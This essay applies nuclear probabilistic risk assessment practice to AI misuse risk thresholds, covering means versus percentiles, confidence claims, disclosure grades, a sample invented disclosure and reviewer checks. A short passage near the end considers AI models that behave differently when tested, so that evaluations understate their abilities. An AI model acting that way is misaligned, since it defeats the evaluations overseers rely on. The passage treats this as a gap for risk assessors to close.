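In 1997 the NRC's staff considered three ways to compare a distribution with a guideline. Callan (1997), in *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation*, set them out for the commissioners:

- Compare the mean with the guideline.
- Find the percentile at which the guideline falls and treat it as the degree of confidence that the plant meets the guideline.
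- Compare the mean with one goal and the 95th percentile with a higher one.

Callan, the agency's executive director for operations, saw no clear theoretical advantage in any of them. All three leave out part of the distribution. The shape of the tails is partly arbitrary, so a high percentile "might give a false sense of assurance". The mean is also sensitive to the tails. The overriding reason for choosing the mean was that the guidelines came from the NRC's safety goals, which the commission had always intended people to compare with means. The commissioners approved the recommendation the following March, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1998).

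No AI risk threshold has that history, so whoever sets one has to say which statistic from the risk estimate to compare with it. A threshold of 0.01 attacks a year is much looser when applied to the median than to the mean.

Callan also argued that a less rigorous treatment of uncertainty was acceptable because the risk calculation was only one of several inputs to the decision. If the decision depended more on the calculation, the NRC would need greater confidence in it. AI developers rely more heavily on their risk estimates than nuclear operators do, so by Callan's reasoning they should carry more of the uncertainty into the decision.

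The NRC's safety goals also leave out deliberate attacks. Smith, Youngblood and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors*, quote the original policy, in which the commission said it had "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk" for sabotage or the theft of nuclear material. It covered these with fixed security requirements instead. The NRC therefore designed its comparison of means with guidelines to address accidents such as pump failures and operator mistakes, whereas AI misuse estimates are about people who are trying to cause harm. The comparison could still work for AI misuse, but the nuclear record is not evidence that it does.

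### A nuclear rule that uses percentiles

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, wrote NEI 18-04 (NEI, 2019), a guideline for licensing new reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant. The guideline sorts possible events by their mean frequency into those expected more than once in 100 years of a plant's operation, those expected less often, down to once in 10,000 years, and rarer ones. If the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of an event's frequency crosses a boundary, the designer has to evaluate the event in both categories. An event with a mean of once in 20,000 years and a 95th percentile of once in 5,000 therefore also has to meet the expectations for the middle category.

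NEI uses a percentile again for its "design basis accidents", in which the analyst assumes that only the equipment with the highest safety classification works. The 95th percentile of the radiation dose from such an accident must be below the legal limit. Most other comparisons use means. The NRC endorsed a later revision of the guideline in June 2020.

The rule about boundaries would be easy to adopt for AI capability tiers. METR's 2025 interval for the length of software tasks that GPT-5 could complete ran from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours. If a company's stricter tier began at three hours, the company would have to apply that tier's safeguards as well, even though METR's central estimate was lower. Outsiders would also know how much doubt triggers the stricter safeguards, which they could not tell from OpenAI's and Anthropic's precautionary decisions in 2025.

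### When is the mean enough?

The mean is enough when only the expected number of attacks matters. Suppose one developer knows the rate is exactly 0.05 a year, and another has a very wide distribution with a mean of 0.05. Both should expect one attack in 20 years. If harm simply adds up across attacks, both face the same expected harm and should make the same choice.

The second developer still has to work out the distribution to calculate the mean. Drouin and colleagues raise the same problem with Capability Category I of the nuclear standard, which requires only a point estimate. They call this "problematic" where the guideline is meant to be compared with a mean.

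In some decisions the width matters even after the developer has calculated the mean correctly, for example when attacks do more damage if they come together. Suppose the rate stays the same for 20 years. With a known rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of at least one attack is 63%. With the wide distribution from the two-step example, the chance is only about 14%, but if there are any attacks, there will be about seven on average. Seven attacks may do more than seven times the damage of one if hospitals or repair crews can't keep up.

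The width also matters to a regulator who approves many AI models using the same method. Independent errors would partly cancel across the models, but if every estimate relies on the same expert panel and that panel underestimates the risk, every approval will be too lenient. The width matters in a third case, when the developer could learn more before deciding.

### Six levels of treatment

A full analysis of uncertainty can be complex and costly. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguishes six levels of treatment and discusses when the most complete one is justified. The levels run from 0 to 5, and the two-step example with shared evidence looks very different at each:

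| Level | Treatment | Two-step example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identify the hazard | Attackers could use the AI model for this |
| 1 | Worst case | All 1,000 attempts succeed every year |
| 2 | Plausible upper bound | 0.1 attacks a year, with both steps at their 95th percentiles |
| 3 | Best estimate | 0.001 attacks a year |
| 4 | Probabilistic estimate that averages over the uncertainty | 0.050 attacks a year |
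| 5 | Probabilistic estimate that shows the uncertainty | 0.00001 to 0.1 attacks a year, with a 21% chance of more than 0.01 |

Level 5 is a two-tier analysis that gives probabilities for the attacks and probabilities for how wrong those estimates might be. This is also called second-order uncertainty.

Level 2 is a common compromise, but how cautious it is depends on whether the steps share evidence. When both steps rest on the same evidence, 0.1 is the 95th percentile of the result. When they rest on separate evidence, 0.1 is the 99th percentile, because both steps are unlikely to be that bad at once, and a longer chain makes the result more extreme still. NEI warns against this arbitrary "stacking" of cautious assumptions and recommends using the uncertainty analysis to avoid it.

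The NRC's regimes suggest that a developer whose mean is a tenth of the threshold can stop at level 4, as long as it has checked its model, while one whose mean is near the threshold needs level 5. Level 3 is best avoided because it looks like a finished estimate but gives the lowest figure in the table.

### The same estimate under different rules

In the two-step example, whether the developer passes depends on the rule at least as much as on the evidence:

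| Rule, with a threshold of 0.01 | Steps rest on separate evidence | Steps rest on the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Median below the threshold | 0.001, passes | 0.001, passes |
| Mean below the threshold | 0.007, passes | 0.050, fails |
| 95th percentile below the threshold | 0.026, fails | 0.1, fails |
| Mean below the threshold and 95th percentile below 0.05 | Passes | Fails |

The median is one-tenth of the threshold in both columns, so a developer that reported it as the mean would be placed in Regime 1 and get the lightest review. With shared evidence, the true mean is in Regime 4. With separate evidence, it is 70% of the threshold, close enough that a cautious reviewer would treat it as Regime 3.

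A percentile rule can be less strict than a rule based on the mean. In the three-step version of the example, the mean is 0.006 and the 95th percentile is 0.001, so a rule based only on the 95th percentile would pass the risk at a threshold of 0.003, even though the mean is twice that. The last rule in the table, which follows Callan's option of two goals, seems the best of the four for AI because the mean reflects rare but very high rates and the percentile limits how likely a moderately high rate can be. Its drawback is that somebody has to choose the second goal.

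### What 95% confidence leaves open

People sometimes replace a distribution with a statement such as "we are 95% confident that the risk is below this limit" and then mistakenly treat the limit as the true value. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, encountered this reasoning in the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s.

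The reactor's main protection system ran on software and was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. At one stage, the argument seemed to be that people were reasonably confident in one in 10,000, so one in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as the true figure.

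Suppose an expert's only statement is that they are 1 − x confident that the probability of failure is below y. In the worst case consistent with that statement, the probability is practically y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The mean can then be as high as:

highest possible mean = (1 − x) × y + x

With 95% confidence that the probability is below 1 in 1,000, the mean could be as high as 5.1%. Almost all of this comes from the 5% chance that the limit is wrong, so a stricter limit hardly helps. Even 99% confidence that the probability is below 1 in 100,000 allows a mean of about 1%, ten times 1 in 1,000. To guarantee a mean of 1 in 1,000 from a single statement of this kind, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the probability is below 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues call this conservatism "very unforgiving" until the system has a long record of working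 without failure.

In the two-step example, the threshold of 0.01 attacks a year corresponds to a success rate of 1 in 100,000 per attempt. A developer that says only that it is 95% confident of meeting the threshold has not ruled out a mean of 50 attacks a year, implausible as that figure is. If it can also rule out a success rate above 1 in 1,000, the highest possible mean falls to about 0.06. That is still six times the threshold, but about 800 times lower than before. A confidence statement about a risk is therefore much more useful with a second statement about how high the risk could be if the first is wrong.

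After Sizewell B, members of a British study group on nuclear safety software suggested that operators should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", to match the existing rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Bishop and colleagues reported that nobody had adopted the suggestion, and that safety standards generally did not address how much confidence a claim needs.

### What a developer can do about a wide interval

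A developer with a wide interval around its risk estimate can usually do more than release the AI model or shelve it. It can gather better evidence, require a safety margin, restrict the model, monitor how people use it, or wait.

The width of an interval helps show how much a better test would be worth. Suppose each successful attack costs society $100 million, and releasing the model without restrictions is worth $2 million a year more than a restricted release that prevents the attacks. The break-even rate is then 0.02 attacks a year. With shared evidence, the mean of 0.050 implies an expected loss of $5 million a year, so the model should be restricted. But there is an 86% chance that the true rate is below 0.02. A test that revealed the true rate would let the developer drop the restrictions in those cases, and would be worth about $1.5 million a year on average. If the developer already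 knew the rate was exactly 0.050, the test would be worth nothing.

With separate evidence, the mean is 0.007 and the model should be released. A perfect test would still be worth about $350,000 a year, because about 7% of the time it would show that the developer should restrict the model. Real tests give imperfect information about the true rate, so these figures are upper limits. The developer would also value the test less than society does, since the losses from attacks fall mostly on other people. This is a good reason for a standard to require tests rather than let the developer decide whether to run them.

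A developer shouldn't count on the test to lower the mean. The mean will most likely fall, but there is a small chance that it will rise sharply. Averaged over all possible results, the new mean equals the old one.

**Adding a margin.** The EU Code leaves the size of its safety margin open. If the developer compares the mean with the threshold, the mean already includes parameter uncertainty, so a margin for that uncertainty would count it twice. The margin should cover what the mean leaves out, such as doubts about the risk model's structure and missing scenarios. The NRC likewise suggests stricter guidelines as one way to deal with an incomplete PRA.

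The NRC lets an operator make up for low confidence in its analysis by limiting how far it applies a change, and it expects a slower, phased introduction when uncertainty is high. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a small group of customers first. In the two-step example with shared evidence, the mean falls below the threshold if the developer can keep attackers to fewer than about 200 attempts a year instead of 1,000. The estimate for each step is still just as uncertain, but it can be further off before the risk exceeds the threshold.

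**Monitoring.** The NRC asks its staff to make sure that the measurements reflect the risk and would show a problem long before it endangered the public. Monitoring is only useful if the developer can act on the results. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it the same day, but it can't withdraw weights it has published. A wide interval should therefore count more against publishing the weights than against offering the same model as a service.

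**Waiting** is the main option before training, when there is no model to test and the intervals are widest. Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to narrow the interval or improve the safeguards. A developer can often get most of the benefit by starting the training run and pausing at set points to test the partly trained model, provided it decides in advance which results would make it stop the run.

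### Do very wide intervals settle anything?

How useful an interval is depends on where the threshold is. If the threshold were one attack a year, a range from 0.00001 to 0.1 attacks a year would be enough to show that the risk is probably acceptable, even though critics can object that a range spanning a factor of 10,000 is no better than admitting ignorance.

A developer can also compare safeguards when the interval is wide. A safeguard that stops half of all attempts halves the median, the mean and every percentile, because the uncertainty about p₁ and p₂ is the same with and without it. The developer can be almost sure that this safeguard is better than one that stops a tenth of attempts, even with little idea how many attacks either would prevent.

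The objection does apply to fine distinctions near a threshold. Callan regarded an increase of one in a million a year in core-damage frequency as about the smallest a PRA can resolve, since minor changes in the calculation can easily move the result by more. That was one reason for allowing smaller increases without a detailed assessment of the plant's total risk. If two competent teams of AI risk modellers would typically differ by a factor of ten, there is no point in arguing over whether a risk is 0.009 or 0.011.

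If the interval extends far to both sides of the threshold and the developer can neither learn more nor restrict the model, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. When the NRC sorts equipment by importance, it generally treats a component as highly significant for safety unless there is compelling evidence that it isn't. An AI standard could set a similar default, but this is a policy choice, and the developer should not present it as a result of the analysis.

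### Would caution at the upper end block every release?

A rule based only on the worst case would block nearly everything, because somebody can always imagine all 1,000 attempts succeeding. A rule based on the 95th percentile is much less demanding. For a lognormal distribution, it is at most 3.9 times stricter than a rule based on the mean, and only 2 times stricter in the two-step example with shared evidence. Most of the caution in that example comes from using the mean instead of the median, which makes the rule 50 times stricter.

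These rules would hold back some AI models that are safe enough. With shared evidence, there is a 79% chance that the true rate is below the threshold, but the mean still fails. Whether that is too strict depends on how the harm from releasing a dangerous model compares with the harm from delaying a safe one. The NRC considers the benefit of a change when the result is near a guideline, and it can approve a change in Regime 4 if the change lowers the plant's overall risk. A developer could make a similar case for an AI model that helps defenders repair software more than it helps attackers, but would need to estimate both effects.

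Developers may also argue that attackers could use a competitor's model anyway, so only the increase in risk should count. The two-step example assumes that attackers have no other route. If they do, the figure to compare would be lower. The NRC judges very small increases without requiring a calculation of the plant's total risk. But an increase of one in a million is a hundredth of the guideline for the total, so a hundred such increases would reach it. The staff therefore planned to track the cumulative effect. No one is responsible for tracking the cumulative effect for AI, so if ten companies each add a small amount of risk and compare only their own increase with a threshold, all ten can pass while the total grows well past it.

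### Would developers shade their intervals?

Any rule that takes account of an interval's width gives developers a reason to understate that width. In the two-step example with shared evidence, the developer puts the 95th percentile for each step at 10 times the median. If it had said 5.8 times, the mean would have fallen from 0.050 to just under 0.01 and the estimate would have passed. The best guess would have stayed at 1 in 1,000, and no reviewer could prove from a handful of expert judgements that 10 was right and 5.8 was wrong. The estimate would also have passed if the developer had claimed that the two steps rest on separate evidence.

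This is the most serious of the three objections, and the nuclear industry has only partly answered it. Callan acknowledged that distributions depend on the analyst, and that any confidence derived from them is also subjective. The staff preferred to address this by separating the evidence from the analyst's judgements and showing how the result changes under reasonable alternatives. An AI developer could do the same by publishing the point at which its decision would change. An outside expert could then dispute a claim such as "We pass only if the 95th percentile for each step is less than 5.8 times the median" without rebuilding the risk model.

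Dropping intervals would not remove the incentive to understate uncertainty. A developer that publishes only a best guess has in effect claimed an interval of zero width, which is the most extreme understatement possible, and a rule based on the median would never penalise it.

Past intervals can also be checked once the true values are known. If a developer's 90% intervals are well calibrated, about 2 in every 20 should miss the true value, and 6 or more should miss only about 1% of the time, provided the misses are independent. Few catastrophic risks will ever provide 20 true values to check against, but the inputs to the risk estimate will provide them much sooner. These inputs include the number of accounts the developer bans for attempted attacks next quarter and a new AI model's score on a test. A developer that is consistently overconfident about the inputs is probably overconfident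 about the risk as well.

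## What could a written requirement say, and how would a reviewer check it?

A reviewer can challenge an understated interval only if the developer had to write down where it came from. US nuclear engineers work under such a requirement. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued the first standard for probabilistic risk assessment in 2002, and the American Nuclear Society later joined it in issuing a combined version. The standard requires analysts to address uncertainty, and NUREG-1855 explains how.

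### How the nuclear standard grades its demands

The standard has two layers. High-level requirements set out in general terms what each part of a PRA must achieve, and every PRA has to meet them. Supporting requirements set the minimum needed to do so, and many of them differ by capability category. A higher category demands more detail, more of the plant's own data and more realism. Drouin and colleagues explain what the original three categories demand on parameter uncertainty:

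| Category | For the inputs | For the final result |
|---|---|---|
| I | A point estimate, with a range or a discussion of the range in words | A point estimate and an interval, with the basis for the interval; the Category II rule where shared evidence matters |
| II | A mean and a distribution for each significant contributor; rougher values for the rest | A mean, with the distributions of significant contributors propagated where shared evidence matters |
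| III | A mean and a distribution for every input | A mean and a distribution propagated from every input, always allowing for shared evidence |

The standard defines an event as significant if accident sequences that include it make up more than 0.5% of the estimated risk from that hazard, or if making the event certain would more than double the risk. An accident sequence is significant if it contributes more than 1% of the risk, or if it is among the largest sequences that together make up 95%. A Category II analysis may therefore leave out 5% of the estimated risk, and the NRC accepts this.

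The requirements for model uncertainty are lighter. Analysts must identify and describe its sources and identify their effect on the PRA. The instruction to compare credible alternatives with a threshold comes from NUREG-1855.

Analysts apply the categories to one requirement at a time, so a single PRA can meet Category II in some places and Category I in others. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) describes Category II as current good practice, which should be enough for most decisions. Category I is enough for some requirements, and occasionally a decision needs more than Category II. For example, analysts don't normally include pipe failures in a PRA, but an operator that wants to change how it inspects its pipes must include them.

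The current edition keeps only Categories I and II. According to the foreword of ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), the committee removed Category III in 2022 because Category II already calls for refined, realistic analysis of the parts that matter most. The committee saw no reason to include extra work in a standard of minimum requirements, though it did not discourage analysts from doing more. The NRC's 2020 guide endorses the 2009 edition, which has all three categories.

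### A draft for AI developers

The nuclear categories need some changes to fit AI. In the two-step example, attackers have to pass both steps, so each step accounts for 100% of the estimated risk. Every input is therefore significant, and Categories II and III would require the same work. A top grade for AI has to require something more, and outside evidence seems the most useful addition, because most of a developer's inputs come from its own tests and the specialists it chose.

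The following table adapts the nuclear categories and the methods of NUREG-1855 to AI risk estimates. No standards body has issued or endorsed it. Each cell is a one-sentence requirement that a developer can pass or fail, and each grade includes the requirements of the grades before it.

| | Parameter uncertainty | Model uncertainty | Completeness uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 | The developer gives a range and a source for every input, and the estimate is at most a tenth of the threshold with every input at its 95th percentile. | The developer names the assumption that would raise the estimate most if it were wrong, and gives the raised estimate. | The developer goes through a published core list of scenarios and gives a reason for each one it left out. |
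| Grade 2 | The developer publishes the median, mean and 90% interval from a simulation that draws linked values for inputs resting on the same evidence. | The developer recalculates the mean under an alternative structure proposed by an outside specialist, and states whether it crosses the threshold. | For each omitted scenario, the developer gives an upper bound on its contribution or states that nobody has bounded it. |
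| Grade 3 | Of the developer's last 20 forecasts with known outcomes, at most five fell outside its 90% intervals. | An outside team builds its own risk model without seeing the developer's, and the developer publishes both means. | Before release, the developer files a list of the kinds of incident it expects, and a year later it reports how many incidents were of other kinds. |

Grade 2 would be the default. Grade 1 is for risks far below the threshold, and its parameter test needs only multiplication. The margin of ten allows for the long upper tail, which in the three-step version of the example makes the mean about six times the 95th percentile. Without the margin, a developer could pass Grade 1 with a mean well above the threshold. The two-step example gives 0.1 on this test, so its developer would have to meet Grade 2.

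Grade 3 is for decisions that a developer can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, and for risk estimates whose mean is close to the threshold. The regulator should assign the grade, since a developer has little reason to volunteer for it.

### A filled-in disclosure

Drouin and colleagues list what a plant's operator should submit with a request. The list includes the scope of the PRA and the reasons for leaving anything out, the guideline, the effect of parameter uncertainty, the relevant sources of model uncertainty, any significant modelling assumptions, and a statement of why the result is acceptable. A Grade 2 disclosure for the two-step example could cover the same ground in a page. The developer, the panel and the dates are invented, like the rest of the example:

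1. We will sell the model only to businesses whose identity we have checked. Under this restriction we estimate a mean of 0.0025 successful attacks a year, against a threshold of 0.01. Without it, the mean would be 0.050.
2. We expect attackers to make 50 attempts a year. For each of the two steps, our median estimate of the success probability is 1 in 1,000, with a 5% chance that the true value is above 1 in 100.
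3. Both probabilities come from the same six specialists, who met in May 2026, so each run of our simulation used one value for both steps. The median result is 0.00005 attacks a year and the 90% interval runs from 0.0000005 to 0.005. We see a 3% chance that the true rate is above the threshold.
4. An outside specialist suggested that one step might be enough. The mean would then be 0.13, which is 13 times the threshold. We give this a 1% chance, which adds 0.0013 to the estimate.
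5. We left out attackers who buy stolen access, who could add up to 0.0005. We also left out theft of the model's weights, which nobody has bounded.
6. With the additions from items 4 and 5, the estimate is 0.0043. It would reach the threshold if attackers made about 115 attempts a year, or if the chance that one step is enough were about 5%.
7. We will suspend sales if we detect 25 attempts in a quarter.
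8. Of our last 20 forecasts with known outcomes, 17 fell within our 90% intervals.

Items 6 and 7 are the most useful to a critic. A critic who thinks there is a 10% chance that one step is enough can conclude from item 6 alone, without rebuilding the simulation, that the developer should not sell the model.

### What would a reviewer check?

The NRC bars people from reviewing work that they or their current boss did or supervised. Reviewers also need experience doing the kind of analysis they are judging, not just reviewing it. These rules will be hard to copy in AI, where few people have built a risk model and many of them have worked together.

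*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI safety assessments often leave their assumptions undocumented, so nobody can verify how far the conclusions apply. Its method includes a protocol for tracing uncertainty, in which assessors split a scenario into parts, judge each part against a scale with reference examples, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement. A reviewer can then trace the uncertainty through each step from the AI system to the harm. In the sample disclosure, the reviewer could trace the 0.0025 estimate to the panel's answers, and those answers to whatever test results the panel saw. If the developer ran those tests on an earlier, weaker version of the model, the estimate describes that version.

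The same trail shows which inputs share evidence. A reviewer can sort the inputs by source and check that the simulation linked every pair with a common source. The reviewer can also check the result by hand, because if all the uncertain inputs move together, the 95th percentile of the result equals the product of the inputs' 95th percentiles. Here that product is 50 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.005, which matches item 3. If the developer had sampled the two steps independently, it would have reported a 95th percentile of about 0.0013 and a mean of about 0.0004.

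Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, over precise probabilities. Bands suit the final result better than the inputs. Suppose the developer had only said that each of the two steps succeeds between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 times. With 1,000 attempts a year, the result could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, so it could fall above or below the threshold. With five such steps, the highest possible result would be 100,000 times the lowest.

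For each important assumption, the NRC's staff check whether the operator understands which part of the PRA the assumption affects, what approach the analysts took, how the assumption changes the result, and whether it biases the result in one direction. A reviewer should also propose alternative model structures, since a developer can choose an alternative that it knows won't change its estimate much.

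Agreement between models on past data does not justify dropping one of them. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) describes two computer codes, MELCOR and MAAP, that predict how a reactor core melts. Both perform well against the available data, but they differ on basic matters such as how far solid debris can block a flow path. Those differences can change the predicted temperatures and amount of hydrogen, and there is little data to settle them. Two AI risk models could similarly agree on today's ransomware and diverge for an AI system that can run an attack by itself. A reviewer should therefore ask for the models to be compared at the capability level the decision is about.

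**Checking the reasons for omissions.** A developer can know about a danger and still omit it for a wrong reason. The same course describes the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where boric acid severely damaged the head of the reactor vessel. At some plants, staff had found acid leaks but greatly underestimated the corrosion because they made wrong assumptions about the leak or its surroundings. If an AI risk estimate says "screened out, the model fails a necessary step", the reviewer should ask to see the failed tests and ask how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

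Reviewers of a PRA also walk through the plant to confirm that the PRA's model matches how the plant was built and is run. Reviewers of an AI risk estimate would similarly use the product as customers receive it, with the same tools and filters. To check the sample disclosure, a reviewer could try to open an account with a false business identity.

**Testing the experts.** A reviewer can ask the panel questions whose answers only the reviewer knows, such as the number of incidents of some kind last year, and count how often the truth falls outside the panel's 90% intervals. If those intervals actually contain the truth only 70% of the time, a 20-question test that allows up to five misses would catch the overconfidence 58% of the time. A 40-question test that allows up to eight would catch it 89% of the time, and a well-calibrated panel would fail less than 2% of the time. These figures assume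 that misses are independent, which is doubtful for questions on related subjects.

Good answers to test questions are also only indirect evidence, because a specialist can be well calibrated about last year's phishing figures and badly wrong about an AI model that nobody has used yet. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists as a limit of Bayesian networks, and it applies equally to any other risk model that relies on specialists.

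**Comparing forecasts with outcomes.** The developer can compare item 2's forecast of 50 attempts a year with the attempts it detects. A reviewer should notice that item 7's limit of 25 detected attempts in a quarter is too high if the developer detects only half of all attempts. Reaching the limit would then mean about 200 attempts a year, and the risk would have passed the threshold long before sales stopped. The limit would have to be about 14, and the developer would need evidence for the share of attempts it detects.

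The restriction also makes the rest of the risk model harder to check. With 50 attempts a year, the developer should expect an attacker to pass the first step only about once in seven or eight years, so seeing no successes proves little. A regulator can learn more by pooling estimates. Suppose it holds 50, each for a different kind of attack. If the true rates average 0.01 successful attacks a year, the regulator should expect one success every two years across all 50, and the chance of three or more in a single year is about 1%. Three successful attacks in the first year would therefore be good evidence that the estimates are too low as a group, though they would not refute any single estimate. Jackson and colleagues list validation and the tracking of assumptions among the field's open questions. They expect progress to depend partly on institutions that can maintain and update risk models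 over time, and only such an institution could run this test.

Reviewers also need a rule for small failures. The NRC counts a requirement as met if most of the PRA meets it and the exceptions are isolated mistakes, though the operator must fix them or show that they don't matter. If the failure is systematic, the requirement is not met. Under the same rule, an AI developer that failed to record the source of one input out of thirty would have to correct the omission, while one that recorded no sources would fail the requirement.

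### Where the draft would struggle

AI risk modellers lack failure data. Nuclear analysts can lack it too, and the NRC accepts formal expert judgement at Categories II and III when information is very limited. The harder problem is that almost every method in AI risk modelling is new. The nuclear standard has had a section on newly developed methods since 2022, and the NRC distinguishes reviewing a new method from reviewing a probabilistic risk assessment that uses it. The same division would suit AI. One group could review SaferAI's method for turning benchmark scores into probabilities, and later reviewers would only have to check that a developer had applied it correctly.

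A standard for a young field can also be introduced for a trial period. In March 2022 the NRC endorsed a PRA standard for reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant, but only for a trial meant to last two years (NRC, *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard*). In August 2026 the NRC reissued its guide with minimal changes, still for trial use, according to a notice reproduced by the law firm Daeryun Law (2026). A trial standard for AI may need a firmer end date, because the models that prompted it will be obsolete within a year or two.

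**There is no agreed list of significant contributors to AI risk.** The nuclear definitions measure each contributor against the *computed* risk, which leaves out any contributor the analysts missed. The 95% rule works in nuclear PRA because analysts broadly agree on what belongs in the total. The NRC's 2020 guide lists hazards to consider, and analysts screen out those that don't matter at their site. Grade 1 of the draft needs a similar list for AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, would be a poor substitute because many of its entries overlap, as Jackson and colleagues note. A regulator could begin with a short list drawn from the EU Code's four risks and add every kind of incident that has already happened.

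The nuclear standard doesn't help with strategic attackers, because its scope excludes accidents that people cause on purpose, such as sabotage and terrorism (ANS 2024). Attackers might also read the risk assessment. They would learn from item 4 of the disclosure that one step may be enough, and from item 7 how many attempts they can make before sales stop. Jackson and colleagues favour disclosure in tiers. The public could see the estimate, its range and the names of the omitted scenarios, while the regulator and the reviewers see everything.

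**Models that behave differently when tested.** Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. If tests understate a model's abilities, the error affects every step at once. The draft should cover this but doesn't. Suppose the developer in the example sees a 5% chance that its tests made both step probabilities ten times too low. Even with each probability capped at 1, the mean rises from 0.0025 to about 0.012, above the threshold, before counting the additions in items 4 and 5. A further sentence at Grade 2 could require the developer to state the chance that its tests understated the model's abilities and apply it to all the affected inputs together.

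**A completed form can pass for understanding.** This is the most serious difficulty, because a consultant could learn to satisfy every sentence in the draft. The NRC's staff found the same problem in the nuclear standard. In a table of comments published by Sandia National Laboratories, they objected that the section on peer review implied that it was only an audit against the requirements. They said reviewers must also determine the PRA's strengths and weaknesses and judge whether its assumptions are appropriate.

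The reviewer could also briefly interview the executive who approved the release, asking what would happen to the mean if the 95th percentile for each step were 20 times the median instead of 10. The mean would rise about tenfold and cross the threshold. An executive who guesses that it would double approved the release without understanding how fragile the decision is. The estimate could still be right, but the executive would not recognise evidence that should change the decision.

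### Should the minimum be words or numbers?

There is a good case for requiring only qualitative statements at first. Developers would have to state the main assumptions and omissions behind every risk conclusion, and the conditions that would overturn it. This rule could apply to all of them straight away, including small ones that have no risk modellers. Requiring numbers too early may lead companies to invent them. Reviewers have also usually found the important mistakes in the assumptions. Nuclear practice seems to support a qualitative approach too. When a result is far below the guideline, Drouin and colleagues generally accept a qualitative argument that parameter and model uncertainty don't affect the decision.

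In that precedent, the operator has already calculated a mean and compared it with a numerical guideline, so the qualitative argument only replaces further analysis of the uncertainty. The precedent gives less support to an AI developer that offers words alone, because that developer has not shown that its risk is far below any guideline. Most of the checks above also need numbers. A reviewer cannot test whether "low" allowed for shared evidence, or find the point at which "moderate" would become unacceptable.

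It is better to require numbers for whatever a developer uses to call a risk acceptable, and to accept words for the rest. The numbers can be rough, since even a very wide range may be enough if all of it is below the threshold. If a developer can't give any range, it can describe the risk in words and restrict the model, but it should not be allowed to claim the risk is below the threshold.
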